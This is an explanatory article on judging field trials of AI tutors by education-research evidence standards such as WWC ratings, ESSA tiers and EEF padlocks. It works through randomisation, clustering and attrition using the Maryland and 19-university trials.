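# Field trials of AI's effects on users, judged by the evidence standards of education research

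## What a field trial measures and where the standards come from

A field trial is an experiment run where people ordinarily study, work or live, rather than in a laboratory. In a field trial of an AI system, some people get the system and others do not, and researchers later compare the two groups on an outcome such as a maths test, an hour's output at work or a loneliness scale. The comparison is meant to show how the people who got the system fared relative to how they would have fared without it. Education researchers have spent more than two decades writing rules for when a study can show this, mostly because schools buy many products and governments wanted to know which of them work.

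The second half of the question is hard to answer because nobody can observe the same student spending the same school year both with an AI tutor and without one. A good trial provides a fair substitute for the missing half of the comparison.

### Why scores, surveys and usage logs fall short

Suppose a school gives an AI maths tutor to all 200 of its 14-year-olds in September. By June, 85% of the students who answer a survey say the tutor helped them, three quarters of the year group have used it, and the average score on a 100-point test has risen from 52 to 61.

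The tutor could have done harm despite these favourable figures, because the students also had a year of ordinary maths lessons. If the lessons alone would have brought them to 60, the tutor raised their scores by one point. If they would have reached 63 without the tutor, because they would have worked through more problems on their own, it lowered their scores by two points. The survey, the usage log and the test scores could be identical in both cases.

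Comparing users with non-users seems like a way out. Say that the 150 students who used the tutor average 64 in June and the 50 who never opened it average 52. But the students who log in to do extra maths are probably the ones who would have done well anyway. Write $Y(1)$ for a student's score with the tutor, $Y(0)$ for the same student's score without it, and $E$ for an average. The 12-point gap then splits into two parts:

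$$E[Y(1)\mid \text{users}] - E[Y(0)\mid \text{non-users}] = \underbrace{E[Y(1)-Y(0)\mid \text{users}]}_{\text{effect on users}} + \underbrace{E[Y(0)\mid \text{users}] - E[Y(0)\mid \text{non-users}]}_{\text{selection bias}}$$

The last term is the gap that would have existed without the tutor. A bigger sample does not shrink it, so a company with ten million users can estimate the left-hand side very precisely and still not know the effect.

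### Random assignment and the effect it identifies

Random assignment means deciding by chance who is offered the system. The school draws 100 of its 200 students at random to get the tutor, and the other 100 get the comparison condition, which is whatever they receive or do instead. Being keen on maths doesn't change a student's chance of being drawn, so the groups differ at the start only by luck, and statisticians can estimate how large those differences are likely to be. Researchers can also draw classes, teachers or whole schools. Whatever they draw is the unit of assignment, and the people who enter a group together form a cluster.

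Now suppose that in June the students with the offer average 61 and the comparison students average 60. That one-point difference is the intention-to-treat effect, the difference between everyone assigned to the AI system and everyone assigned to the comparison, whether or not they used it. The first group's average includes the 25 students who never opened the tutor. Leaving them out would bring back the selection bias, because the comparison group also has students who would have ignored the tutor, and nobody can tell which ones they are. Counting non-users also reflects what a school would get if it bought the product, since some of its students wouldn't use it either.

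The effect on students who actually used the tutor, called the treatment-on-the-treated effect, is the 1-point effect of the offer divided by the share of students who used it. With 75% of the first group using the tutor and nobody in the second, that is 1 ÷ 0.75, or about 1.3 points. This calculation is valid only if the offer had no effect on the students who ignored it.

A study that does not assign its groups at random is a quasi-experiment. For instance, it might compare a school that bought the tutor with a neighbouring school that did not. Researchers have to show baseline equivalence, meaning that the groups they analysed were similar on measures taken before the trial began, and they usually adjust statistically for the remaining differences. They can do this for the previous year's test scores, but rarely for ambition or the reasons one head teacher signed the contract and the other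 declined.

Random assignment also doesn't stop researchers from searching the results for a favorable one. They can compare test scores, grades and attendance, then repeat each comparison for girls, boys and weak readers. If a product has no effect, 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% threshold have a 64% chance of producing at least one result that looks like a real effect. Researchers can address this by pre-registering the trial, which means publishing a dated record of its outcomes and analysis before the results are known. They may still explore their data, but readers can see which result they had planned to report.

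Trials use different tests, so researchers convert differences into effect sizes, expressed in standard deviations (SD) of the outcome. The SD is a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average. The standardised mean difference is

$$d = \frac{\bar{y}_T - \bar{y}_C}{s_p}, \qquad s_p = \sqrt{\frac{(n_T-1)s_T^2 + (n_C-1)s_C^2}{n_T+n_C-2}}$$

where $\bar{y}$ is a group's average, $s$ its standard deviation and $n$ its size, for the AI group ($T$) and the comparison group ($C$). In small samples this formula runs slightly high, and multiplying by $1 - 3/(4N-9)$, with $N$ the total number of people, corrects it. If scores in the invented school have an SD of 10 points, the tutor's effect size is 0.10.

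The margin of error matters as much as the estimate. The random draw removed bias from the comparison, but chance differences between the groups remain. With 100 students in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.8 to +3.8 points, so the result is consistent with either a useful tutor or a mildly harmful one.

### The What Works Clearinghouse

The No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 directed American schools to rely on "scientifically based research" but gave them no easy way to identify it. The US Department of Education founded the What Works Clearinghouse (WWC) in 2002 to identify such research, and the department's new research arm, the Institute of Education Sciences (IES), soon took it over. Sparks (2024), in *What Works Clearinghouse*, describes widespread early complaints that it was too slow to release findings anyone could act on, though experts now credit it with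 helping to drive the movement for evidence-based policy.

The WWC's certified reviewers, who have to pass an exam, grade other people's studies against a handbook; the WWC does not run trials itself. Under the current edition, What Works Clearinghouse (2022), reviewers start with the outcome measure. It has to appear to measure what it is meant to measure, give consistent results, work the same way in both groups, and not be "overaligned", meaning it must not give one group an unfair advantage. A quiz built from the exercises that an AI tutor drills would probably fail that last test. Reviewers then look for confounding factors, meaning anything besides the product that lines up completely with one group. If one teacher's classes use the AI system and other teachers' classes do not, nobody can separate the system's effect from the teacher's, so the study fails the review.

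After that come the assignment process and changes in who is left in each group. Attrition, the loss of outcome data for people already assigned, can undo a fair draw, and the WWC has a formula for how much is too much. Each finding ends up with one of three ratings:

- *Meets WWC Standards Without Reservations* goes to strong designs with sound execution. A randomised trial with low attrition can earn it. So can a regression discontinuity design, where a cut-off such as a test score decides who gets the product, and a single-case design, which follows a few students through repeated measurements.
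- *Meets WWC Standards With Reservations* is the ceiling for a quasi-experiment, however careful, and for a randomised trial that lost too many people.
- *Does Not Meet WWC Standards* covers the rest.

The WWC does not rate studies that only compare one group before and after, because they would always fail its standards. It would therefore exclude the invented school's rise from 52 to 61.

The top rating means only that the product very probably caused the difference found in the study. A trial that finds harm or no effect can also earn it, because the WWC rates effectiveness separately. The WWC sets no minimum sample size or duration, so a two-week trial with 40 students is eligible. If a school received an AI tutor together with extra staff training, the rating applies to the combination. Pre-registration does not affect the rating. It is part of a separate set of IES principles that researchers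 are encouraged to follow, which also covers cost reporting and a proper description of what the comparison group received.

What Works Clearinghouse's *Study Review Protocol* (2025) generally treats intention-to-treat results as a study's main findings and treatment-on-the-treated results as supplementary. In reading and mathematics, main findings must come from tests that are independent of the study's authors and the product's developer. Exams written by individual teachers or schools are not eligible at all.

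The WWC rates a study only if most of its participants are in the United States or another mainly English-speaking member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. A trial of an AI tutor in Nigeria or Turkey therefore cannot get a WWC rating, whatever its quality. The participants must also be learners or people who teach or serve them, which excludes office workers and chatbot users in general.

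### Evidence tiers and padlocks

The Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015, which replaced No Child Left Behind, sorts evidence into four tiers. Tier 1, "strong", requires at least one well-designed and well-implemented experiment with a statistically significant benefit. Tier 2, "moderate", can be met with a quasi-experiment, and Tier 3, "promising", with a correlational study that has statistical controls for selection bias. Tier 4 requires only a research-based rationale and an ongoing effort to study the effects. Certain federal school-improvement funds can pay only for programmes in the first three tiers.

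The What Works Clearinghouse (WWC) has reported tiers alongside its own ratings since 2019. It applies them more strictly than the statute alone requires, also considering sample size, the number of sites and whether there are overriding negative effects. Federal regulations require at least 350 students across more than one site for the top two tiers, so a faultless trial that finds a clear benefit is placed in Tier 3 if it took place in a single school.

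So a tier, unlike a research rating, does indicate that something worked, but it is also easier to abuse. A company does not legally need anyone's approval to print a tier on a brochure. It can claim Tier 4 for an AI product that no researcher has yet tried on a student, so a buyer can learn almost nothing from the label "ESSA-aligned" alone.

In England, the Education Endowment Foundation (EEF), an independent charity, pays for trials, hires independent evaluators to run them and then rates how secure each result is, from zero to five padlocks. The rating starts from the lowest of three scores, which cover the trial's design, its attrition and the smallest effect it could reliably have detected. Reviewers can then remove padlocks for other threats to validity, such as poor implementation or reporting that departs from the published plan.

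The big difference from the WWC is that the EEF also scores a trial on how small an effect it could detect. Five padlocks require a randomised trial that can detect an effect of 0.2 SD and loses no more than about a tenth of its sample. The invented trial of 200 students, with no pre-test to make the estimate more precise, could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 SD or larger. It could earn the WWC's top rating but would fall well short of five padlocks. Like the WWC's research ratings, padlocks measure how secure a finding is, so a five-padlock trial may well show that a programme did nothing. The EEF reports the size of the effect separately, as months of extra progress.

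### The clearinghouse after the 2025 cuts

In February 2025 the Trump administration revoked nearly $900 million in education contracts, most of them apparently from IES, according to Education Week's *Educators Reeling as Trump Takes 'Sledgehammer' to Education Department Contracts* (2025). The cuts included the WWC's work. Layoffs followed in March. *Institute of Education Sciences*, published on December 1, 2026 by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports that 170 of 192 staff had left and 108 contracts had been terminated.

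By June 2025 the department had approved restoring the WWC's website and its training for reviewers, but not the reviewing of research, according to Youth Today's *Education department reinstates some research and data activities* (2025). Old reviews alone are not much help to a school choosing between AI products. Governing reported that the department chose this partial restart without a court order, while research associations were suing over the cuts.

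Reviewing then resumed, and the Institute of Education Sciences' *Updated Study Review Protocol and new study reviews available* (February 2026) reports 271 new study reviews since October. A pilot process now assigns two people to most reviews instead of three. The WWC may also use AI tools, including large language models, to search the literature, extract data and help apply the standards, though certified humans must still conduct each review. It is not yet known whether two reviewers and a language model catch as much as three reviewers did. The pilot is supposed to show whether two reviewers are enough.

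The WWC's future is unclear. A report that the U.S. Department of Education received in February 2026 recommended narrowing the WWC to practice guides and similar tools. Practice guides recommend teaching methods and do not focus on branded products, so public ratings of individual AI tutors would presumably become rarer under that plan. The department did not commit to the recommendations, according to Chalkbeat's *U.S. Department of Education releases vision for reshaping federal research after DOGE cuts* (2026). Brookings' *Rebuilding IES to amplify the impact of education research on student outcomes* notes that Congress roughly maintained the institute's funding.

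In December 2026 GAO found that IES still had no strategic vision and no workforce plan. The top post at the centre that publishes the WWC's handbook had been vacant since July 2025. *Layoffs Put Education Department's Research Arm "At Risk"* (Blake, 2026) quotes a department spokesperson's reply that the institute "has continued to execute its core mission". The institute has rehired some of the people it dismissed.

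Fesler, Martinez and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* that AI tools are developing faster than researchers can evaluate them. Even a fully staffed clearinghouse would therefore struggle to keep up. Buyers will mostly have to read trials themselves, and the WWC's top rating, where one exists, covers only some of what they need to know.

| Standard | Question to ask | Does a top WWC rating settle it? |
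|---|---|---|
| Assignment | Did chance decide who got the system, and how many students, classes or schools went into the draw? | Mostly; it sets no minimum sample |
| Attrition | How many of the people assigned are missing from the results, and did one group lose more? | Yes |
| Comparison condition | What did the other group receive or do instead? | No |
| Implementation | How many people used the system as planned, and for how long? | No |
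| Outcome measure | Who wrote the test, when did people take it, and could they use AI during it? | Partly |
| Effect size | How large is the difference in SD for everyone assigned, and how wide is the margin of error? | No |
| Pre-registration | Did the researchers publish their outcomes and analysis before they saw results? | No |

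## Random assignment and how many units were assigned

Jing Liu of the University of Maryland released two studies of AI tutors in October 2026, with opposite results. One, described by Barshay (2026) in *Same researcher, opposite results*, followed 6,000 middle schoolers in Arizona who had access to Goblins, a maths practice website with an AI tutor. Students who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher on the year-end test than similar students who used the site less or not at all. The other study found that an AI assistant at Liu's university lowered grades by about a third of an SD.

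The Arizona study had no random assignment. Teachers chose which students to give the problems to, and the students who did more of them may have been keener on maths, so the 0.11 SD has the same weakness as the gap between users and non-users in the invented school. The Maryland study did use random assignment, which would normally make it the more credible of the two, but it assigned only 30 instructors, and very few of the students who could use the assistant ever did.

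### What a draw secures and how it breaks

With random assignment, the two groups differ at the start only by chance, both in measured traits such as earlier grades and in traits that nobody measured. A confidence interval accounts for these chance differences, provided that the researchers calculate it for the assignment procedure they actually used and keep everyone in their assigned group for the analysis.

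Schools and researchers can spoil random assignment in many ways. A head teacher who receives the list of assignments may swap two classes because one of the teachers hates computers. A researcher may add an enthusiastic school that signed up after the draw, or drop instructors who turned out to dislike the product. Reviewers at the What Works Clearinghouse (WWC) call such a trial compromised and judge it roughly as they would a quasi-experiment, so it cannot earn the top rating.

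Blocking prevents some of the imbalances that chance can create between groups. Researchers group similar units into blocks and randomize separately within each block. For instance, two instructors who both teach introductory statistics might form a block, with a coin toss deciding which of them gets the AI system. The statistics courses then can't all end up in the same group.

The analysis also has to account for the blocks, especially when the odds of getting the AI system differ between them. Suppose the system has no effect on grades. A hard course, where grades average 70, has 200 students with the system and 100 without it. An easy course, where grades average 80, has 100 with it and 200 without. If researchers pool the two courses, the AI group averages 73.3 and the comparison group 76.7, so the system seems to lower grades by more than three points. Comparing students only within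 their own course gives the correct estimate of zero.

### Why whole classes go into the draw

Randomly assigning individual students would give a trial the most units, but it often doesn't suit AI systems. Maryland's assistant is inside the course website, where everyone enrolled can see it. Even if the software could hide it from half the class, students compare notes, so the comparison students would get some of the help second-hand. Instructors may also teach differently once the tool is there, for example by changing the homework, which affects every student in the class.

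Some treatments include a class activity. Higa and Mouganie (2025), in *Can a Tutor AI improve learning and other educational outcomes*, registered a trial in which some students get an AI tutor to use in their own time, while others also attend workshops where they solve exercises with it under the instructor's supervision. The workshops take place in class, and the researchers randomly assign whole sections, meaning separate classes of the same course.

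### What 2,379 students are worth

Assigning whole classes instead of individual students greatly reduces a trial's statistical precision. Students of one instructor share the same lectures, exam and grading habits, so their grades are more alike than those of students picked at random. The eightieth student of the same instructor therefore adds little new information. Statisticians measure this resemblance with the intraclass correlation, $\rho$, which is the share of the outcome's total variance that lies between clusters, such as classes. At $\rho = 0$, members of a cluster are no more alike than members of a random group, and at $\rho = 1$, everyone in a cluster has the same score.

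If $\sigma^2$ is the total variance and a cluster has $m$ students, the variance of the cluster's average is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{y}) = \rho\sigma^2 + \frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{m} = \frac{\sigma^2}{m}\,\bigl[1 + (m-1)\rho\bigr]$$

If the $m$ students were unrelated, the variance would be $\sigma^2/m$. The factor in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of students by it gives the equivalent number of independent observations.

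The Maryland trial had 2,379 students under 30 instructors, or about 79 each. Take $\rho$ to be 0.1, which is an assumption and not a figure from the trial. The design effect is then 1 + 78.3 × 0.1, or about 8.8, and the 2,379 students are worth roughly 270 independent observations. Other assumptions give quite different answers:

| Assumed ρ | Design effect | Independent observations | Rough 95% margin of error, in SD |
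|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 2,379 | ±0.08 |
| 0.05 | 4.9 | 484 | ±0.18 |
| 0.10 | 8.8 | 269 | ±0.24 |
| 0.20 | 16.7 | 143 | ±0.33 |

These margins assume clusters of equal size, half of them in each group, and no adjustment for blocks or earlier grades. Good blocking would narrow the margins, and uneven enrolment would widen them. For course grades, $\rho$ could easily exceed 0.1, because instructors often write their own exams and decide how generously to mark them. When a study ignores clustering and doesn't report its own $\rho$, WWC reviewers correct the result, using a $\rho$ of 0.20 for achievement outcomes.

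Suppose $\rho$ is 0.1 and the product has no effect. Without the correction, researchers who analysed the data as if they had drawn 2,379 separate students would report a statistically significant effect, in one direction or the other, about half the time.

Recruiting more students per instructor barely helps. With $\rho$ at 0.1, 30 instructors can never provide the equivalent of more than 30 ÷ 0.1 = 300 independent observations, however many students each of them teaches. Adding another 30 instructors with classes of the same size would double the effective sample size.

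### One class on each side

The smallest possible cluster trial has one class with AI and one without. A comparison in an economics course at the University of Massachusetts Amherst had this structure. If the AI section does better, the reason may be the AI, the hour at which the section met, or a few talkative students who got everyone else asking questions. Having the same person teach both sections rules out the teacher as an explanation, but not the class time or the students.

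Tossing a coin to decide which section gets the AI wouldn't solve this. One way to test a result is to list every possible assignment and count how many would give a gap between the AI and non-AI sections at least as large as the real one if the AI had no effect. With two sections there are only two possible assignments, and they give the same gap with opposite signs, so the two-sided p-value is 1 whatever results the students get. Three sections in each group allow 20 assignments, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.10. Getting below 0.05 takes four sections in each group, which allow 70 assignments.

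Under the WWC's rule on confounding factors, a finding fails if a single teacher, class or school makes up the whole of one group and does not also appear in the other. The WWC's handbook calls this an "N = 1" confounding factor. A comparison of one class with twenty others still fails, even if the one class has 300 students. Time can also be a confounding factor. If a school compares this year's students, who have an AI tutor, with last year's, who did not, it cannot separate the tutor's effect from the effects of everything else that changed between the two years.

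### When groups have to show they were alike

A randomised trial that keeps nearly all its participants does not need to show baseline equivalence, because the confidence interval already allows for unlucky draws. Quasi-experiments do need to, and so do compromised trials and trials that lost too many people. WWC reviewers take the people in the final analysis and express the difference between the groups before the trial in SD:

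- Up to 0.05 SD, the groups count as equivalent.
- Above 0.05 and up to 0.25 SD, they count as equivalent only if the analysis adjusts for the baseline measure.
- Above 0.25 SD, the finding fails, and no adjustment can rescue it.

In the invented school, where test scores have an SD of 10 points, the limits are half a point and two and a half points. The upper limit exists because adjustment relies on a model of how earlier scores predict later ones, and the result depends more on that model when the groups are further apart. The 0.25 SD limit is still generous, at more than twice the 0.11 SD difference in the Goblins study. A quasi-experiment can therefore pass even if the starting difference between its groups is much larger than the effect it reports.

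In small cluster trials, even correctly done random assignment often leaves the groups different at baseline. With 15 instructors in each group and $\rho = 0.1$, the baseline gap would exceed 0.05 SD in about two thirds of simple random assignments and 0.25 SD in about one in 25.

### The University of Maryland trial

Maryland's Virtual Study Assistant is a chatbot that the university built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It answers mainly from materials that the instructor selects on the university's learning platform. Provost Jennifer King Rice wanted evidence before offering it to all 40,000 students and asked Liu to study it. Rice also co-wrote the resulting paper with nine others, so the university was testing its own product. This is less of a concern because the results were not flattering.

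The University of Maryland's *Participants Sought for Campus Study of AI Classroom Support* invited instructors to join for the autumn 2025 semester, so the trial covers instructors willing to try the assistant. The researchers grouped instructors of identical or similar courses into blocks and randomly assigned them within each block. Fifteen instructors got the assistant, along with how-to guides, suggested talking points and a weekly email about usage. The other 15 taught as usual.

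Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026) report in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* that, among sections of the same course, access to the assistant lowered final grades by 0.37 SD and participation on the learning platform by 0.90 SD. Participation includes discussion posts, assignment submissions and quizzes. The estimated drop in grades was larger among students who were the first in their family to attend university.

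These are intention-to-treat effects. *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026) wrongly describes the trial as a comparison of users with nonusers. Rice told Palmer that "we don't have clear findings from the study", and the university has put off a wider release.

Liu, Sweet and colleagues wrote a second version of the paper, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, for a National Bureau of Economic Research conference, and it was circulating by early December. Its abstract adds a result missing from the October abstract, that grades across all courses fell by 0.29 SD (p < 0.10). Researchers normally write p < 0.10 when p lies between 0.05 and 0.10, which means that a 95% confidence interval would include zero.

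So the October abstract gave only the stronger of the two grade results. There is a decent argument for preferring that result, since comparing two instructors of the same course is cleaner than comparing instructors of two similar courses. But the same-course blocks contain fewer instructors, and the choice is much more convincing if the researchers made it before they saw the grades.

The wording also differs. The October title refers to "AI Tutoring", while the conference title refers to "Access to" an AI tutor. According to the October abstract, the tutor may "displace" engagement with other learning activities, and according to the conference abstract, it may "reduce" it. The conference wording is safer because "displace" implies that students used the tutor in place of something else, and most of them didn't use it at all.

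### A large effect with few users

Two weeks after the paper came out, Brendan Bartanen, an education professor, published a long critique centred on low use, *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (2026). He praises the researchers for managing to run a randomised trial and for describing it thoroughly, but argues that many of their main claims are "at best, unsupported and, at worst, just plain wrong".

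Bartanen's evidence comes from the paper. Only about 15% of the students with access ever used the assistant, and about 40% of those had a single session. One or two science and technology courses accounted for much of the use, which clustered around exam dates, while most courses had almost none. The assistant gave direct answers by default. Instructors could switch it to a mode that guides students towards an answer, but only two had that mode on at the end of the term. He concludes that the little use there was could hardly count as tutoring.

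The request logs support him on this. Liu and colleagues found that 73.8% of requests sought information, explanations or solutions. Another 11.3% involved practice or test preparation, and just 0.7% asked for feedback on the student's own work. The researchers caution that their findings concern the assistant as they configured and introduced it, and do not establish what more guided AI tutoring would do.

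Bartanen would have expected so little use to have an effect close to zero. He thinks a reader could reasonably dismiss the large negative results for that reason alone.

These effects are implausibly large. If the assistant affected only the students who used it, the treatment-on-the-treated effect would be 0.37 ÷ 0.15, or about 2.5 SD. A fall of that size would move a middling student into the bottom 1% of the class, yet many users opened the chatbot only once. This division mixes two samples, since the 0.37 comes from the same-course blocks and the 15% from all students with access. Using the 0.29 SD for all courses gives 1.9 SD, which is still not believable. The same calculation for participation gives 6 SD.

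So if the effects are real, most of the students harmed must never have used the assistant. The researchers accept this and, in a passage that Bartanen quotes, point to "the broader AI environment in the university and society". Students already had ChatGPT and other private tools, and they may have relied on them more because an official assistant on the course page may have made AI use seem expected, or at least allowed. The pseudonymous commentator L O L G O P (2026) gives this reading in *Students Got an AI Tutor Built for Their Class* and adds that grades also fell among students who never used the assistant.

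Use of the assistant was not randomly assigned, so comparing only non-users with the comparison group could be biased. This bias probably makes a fall harder to find. Students with the weakest high-school grades were generally the most likely to use the assistant, so those who ignored it should, if anything, have done slightly better than the comparison group. The researchers' explanation is therefore possible, but testing it would require a record of how much students in both groups used ChatGPT and similar tools.

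The instructors could also have caused the drop in participation. They design the online activities and award the grades, and they knew whether they had the assistant. If some of them set fewer quizzes or discussions because they expected students to ask the chatbot, recorded participation would fall even if students didn't change their habits. In a survey, users were more likely than non-users in the same classrooms to report asking their instructor fewer questions, but there were too few users for this to explain much of the drop.

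With only 30 instructors, the 0.29 SD gap could also be due to chance, since a few strict graders on one side can move the average. If the assistant had no effect, a gap at least that large in either direction would still appear 5 to 10 times in 100. The 0.90 SD drop in participation is harder to attribute to chance. Instructors differ enormously in how much they do online, so $\rho$ for this outcome could be far above 0.1, but even at 0.5 the margin of error would be roughly ±0.5 SD. The courses with the assistant probably did have less online activity, whether because of the students or the instructors.

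The trial is still informative about the provost's decision. If p for the all-course estimate lay between 0.05 and 0.10, the confidence interval reaches no higher than about +0.06 SD, so switching the assistant on with this much support probably did not raise grades by much. The trial is poor evidence that using an AI tutor lowers grades. Halving the margin of error would take many more instructors, about 120, however many students each one teaches.

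## Attrition and exclusions after assignment

Random assignment makes two groups alike at the start, but researchers compare them weeks or months later, when some people are usually missing from the data. In the invented school, 100 students were assigned the AI tutor and 100 were not. Suppose the tutor doesn't improve learning, and it discourages the ten weakest students in its group so much that they skip the June test. Their absence raises the tutor group's average by about two points while the comparison group's average stays the same, so the tutor appears to improve scores.

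Overall attrition, the share of all assigned people whose outcome is missing from the analysis, is 5% in this example. Differential attrition, the gap between the two groups' rates, is 10 percentage points. The comparison could still be biased if both groups lost the same number of people. If the AI group had lost its ten weakest students and the comparison group its ten strongest, differential attrition would be zero but the error would be twice as large. Both rates cover only people who were assigned to a group, so they omit those who refuse to enter a trial, such as software developers who decline to work without AI.

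### The model behind the attrition limits

What Works Clearinghouse (WWC) reviewers cannot measure the attrition bias in a given trial because nobody knows how the absent students would have scored. Instead, they estimate how large the bias could plausibly be, using a calculation from the WWC's 2013 white paper *Assessing Attrition Bias*.

The model gives each student an unobserved propensity to respond, $z$, which follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and SD 1. If a proportion $P$ of a group takes the test, it is the students with the highest $z$ who do. Test scores, also in SD, depend partly on the same propensity:

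$$y = \alpha z + u$$

Here $u$ is everything about a score that has nothing to do with turning up, and $\alpha$ is the correlation between scores and the propensity to respond. At $\alpha = 0$, absence is random and costs the trial only precision. At $\alpha = 1$, the absentees are exactly the lowest scorers. For values in between, the students who take the test score higher on average than their whole group would have. If the product has no effect, the difference between the two groups' averages is pure bias:

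$$B = \alpha_T\,\frac{\varphi\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(1-P_T)\bigr)}{P_T} - \alpha_C\,\frac{\varphi\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(1-P_C)\bigr)}{P_C}$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal curve, and $T$ and $C$ stand for the AI and comparison groups. The bias can come from different response rates, from different correlations, or from both.

The WWC tolerates a bias of up to 0.05 SD, or about two percentile points for a student in the middle of a national distribution. It considered it acceptable for a trial to report an effect of 0.25 SD when the true effect is 0.20, but thought an error of 0.10 fairly large. This tolerance is a judgement, and Deke and Chiang (2017) found in *The WWC Attrition Standard* that it affects the limits on attrition more than anything else in the model. A bias of 0.05 is a fifth of an effect of 0.25, but half of the invented tutor's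 effect of 0.10.

To turn the tolerance into limits, the WWC plugs in two pairs of correlations. The cautious pair is 0.45 and 0.39, and the optimistic pair is 0.27 and 0.22. The larger correlation always goes to the group that lost more people, so that the two sources of bias add up and do not cancel. What Works Clearinghouse's *Procedures and Standards Handbook, Version 5.0* (2022) lists the resulting boundaries, which include these:

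| Overall attrition | Largest allowed gap, cautious (points) | Largest allowed gap, optimistic (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.3 | 10.9 |
| 20% | 5.4 | 10.0 |
| 25% | 4.8 | 9.2 |
| 31% | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| 40% | 2.6 | 6.0 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 3.7 |
| 58% | none | 1.9 |

An older WWC guideline set fixed limits on attrition of 20% overall and 7 percentage points between the groups. Under the model, a study can make up for high overall attrition if its groups lose people at similar rates.

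Suppose 30 of the 100 students with the tutor miss the June test, and 20 of the 100 without it. Overall attrition is 25% and the gap between the groups is 10 percentage points, which is too much under either boundary. The formula's two fractions are 0.497 for the AI group and 0.350 for the comparison group, so the cautious estimate of the bias is 0.45 × 0.497 − 0.39 × 0.350, or about 0.087 SD. The optimistic estimate is 0.057 SD. On the school's test, these biases are 0.9 and 0.6 points, and the tutor's whole apparent effect was one point. If each group had lost 25 students, the bias would have been below 0.03 SD under both assumptions and the trial would have passed.

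A trial that exceeds the What Works Clearinghouse (WWC) attrition limits can still earn the WWC's middle rating by showing baseline equivalence. When researchers assign whole classes or schools, reviewers apply the limits twice, first to the loss of whole clusters and then to the loss of people within the remaining clusters.

Reviewers have to justify their choice of boundary. The optimistic boundary suits a product that is unlikely to affect who stays, such as a supplementary curriculum taught in school hours. The cautious boundary suits programmes outside school hours, elective courses, and college programmes that could influence enrolment, and is the default when reviewers cannot justify either choice.

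Some evidence supports the correlations. Using three large trials with schoolchildren, the white paper compared the pre-test scores of children who later took the final test with those of children who did not. The larger correlation in each comparison ranged from 0.06 to 0.28, so even the optimistic pair was conservative for most of them. In an addendum, the What Works Clearinghouse found that the two groups' correlations differed by 0.06 or less in six of eight estimates. University students and adults, who take part in many of the AI trials, may well behave differently.

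### When researchers remove people themselves

Researchers also remove people from trials. The WWC does not count these exclusions as attrition when researchers analyse a random subsample, or drop students for something decided before the product was introduced, such as a special education plan, as long as they apply the same rule to both groups. It also does not count losses from a hurricane or pandemic that affected both groups alike.

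An exclusion clearly linked to the assignment is worse than ordinary attrition because it compromises the trial. The handbook's example is a study that drops schools from the intervention group because they implemented the programme badly. Badly organised schools in the comparison group had nothing to implement, so they stay in, and the intervention group looks better than it should. Pre-registering such a rule does not remove the imbalance. A trial of Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, avoided the problem by keeping every student who entered.

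### The 19-university trial

In November 2026, a month after the Maryland paper, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) reported the opposite result from a much larger trial in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*. They studied 7,200 students in applied courses such as statistics, forecasting and optimisation over three semesters, from spring 2025 to spring 2026. Each of the 42 instructors wrote a proposal for using AI in a particular course and got technical help to build it. The tools included chatbots that coach students through a problem with questions, practice-exam generators, and simulated clients for students to interview.

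The unit of assignment was the class, which the researchers define as one instructor teaching one course. They grouped classes by subject and level, mostly in twos and threes, and randomly chose which classes in each group would introduce AI immediately and which would wait at least one term. Twenty-nine classes were assigned to immediate use and 21 to the delay. Three more classes were assigned to the delay but withdrew before their instructors learned of the assignment, so it can't have caused them to withdraw. Some classes ran again in later terms, so the trial covers 67 experimental class-terms (one class in one term).

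The researchers then compared each class with its own past. They used a difference-in-differences regression, which asks whether scores rose more, relative to earlier years, in classes with AI than in classes without it:

$$s_{nti} = c_n + d_t + \beta_0 A_{nt} + \beta_1 L_{nt} + e_{nti}$$

Here $s$ is the standardised exam score of student $i$ in class $n$ and term $t$, and $e$ is the error. The class effect $c_n$ accounts for whatever is constant about a class and its instructor, and the term effect $d_t$ accounts for whatever happened to all classes in that term. $A$ equals 1 in the term when the class first used AI, and $L$ equals 1 in any later term, so $\beta_0$ is the effect of introducing AI.

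Learning rose by 0.32 SD in the student-level analysis (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59) and by 0.26 SD in the class-level analysis (0.02 to 0.51). Engagement and course ratings did not change detectably. These learning estimates rest on 44 of the 67 class-terms. The other 23, about a third of the trial, dropped out of the analysis for five reasons:

| Reason | Class-terms | Students |
|---|---|---|
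| Students could have used AI in the assessments | 10 | 869 |
| Major change to the curriculum or assessments | 6 | 972 |
| New instructor | 4 | 383 |
| Little or no use of the planned AI | 2 | 186 |
| Left out of the draw by mistake | 1 | 22 |
| Total | 23 | 2,432 |

The researchers had to exclude the single class-term at the bottom because they had mistaken two versions of a course for one and never randomised the second. The ten exclusions for new instructors and changed courses followed the pre-registered protocol, and they make sense when each class serves as its own benchmark. They could still be related to the assignment, because an instructor who has just built a set of AI tools has more reason to redesign the course than one who has been told to wait.

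At 34% overall attrition, the WWC allows the two groups' attrition rates to differ by at most 3.5 percentage points under its cautious boundary and 7.4 under its optimistic one. With 29 and 21 classes in the groups, each lost class raises its group's rate by three to five points, so a difference of one or two lost classes would be enough to exceed these limits.

The two class-terms without the planned AI match the handbook's example almost exactly. One instructor ran out of time to make the AI agents accurate enough, and the other did not properly tell students about them. Both class-terms were in the treated group, but the main estimates leave them out. Li and colleagues address this well with instrumental-variable regressions, which keep both class-terms in their assigned group and use only the differences in AI use that the draw created. These regressions follow the same idea as the treatment-on-the-treated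 calculation, and their results are similar to the main estimates. The pre-registered analysis was one of these regressions, not the simpler main one.

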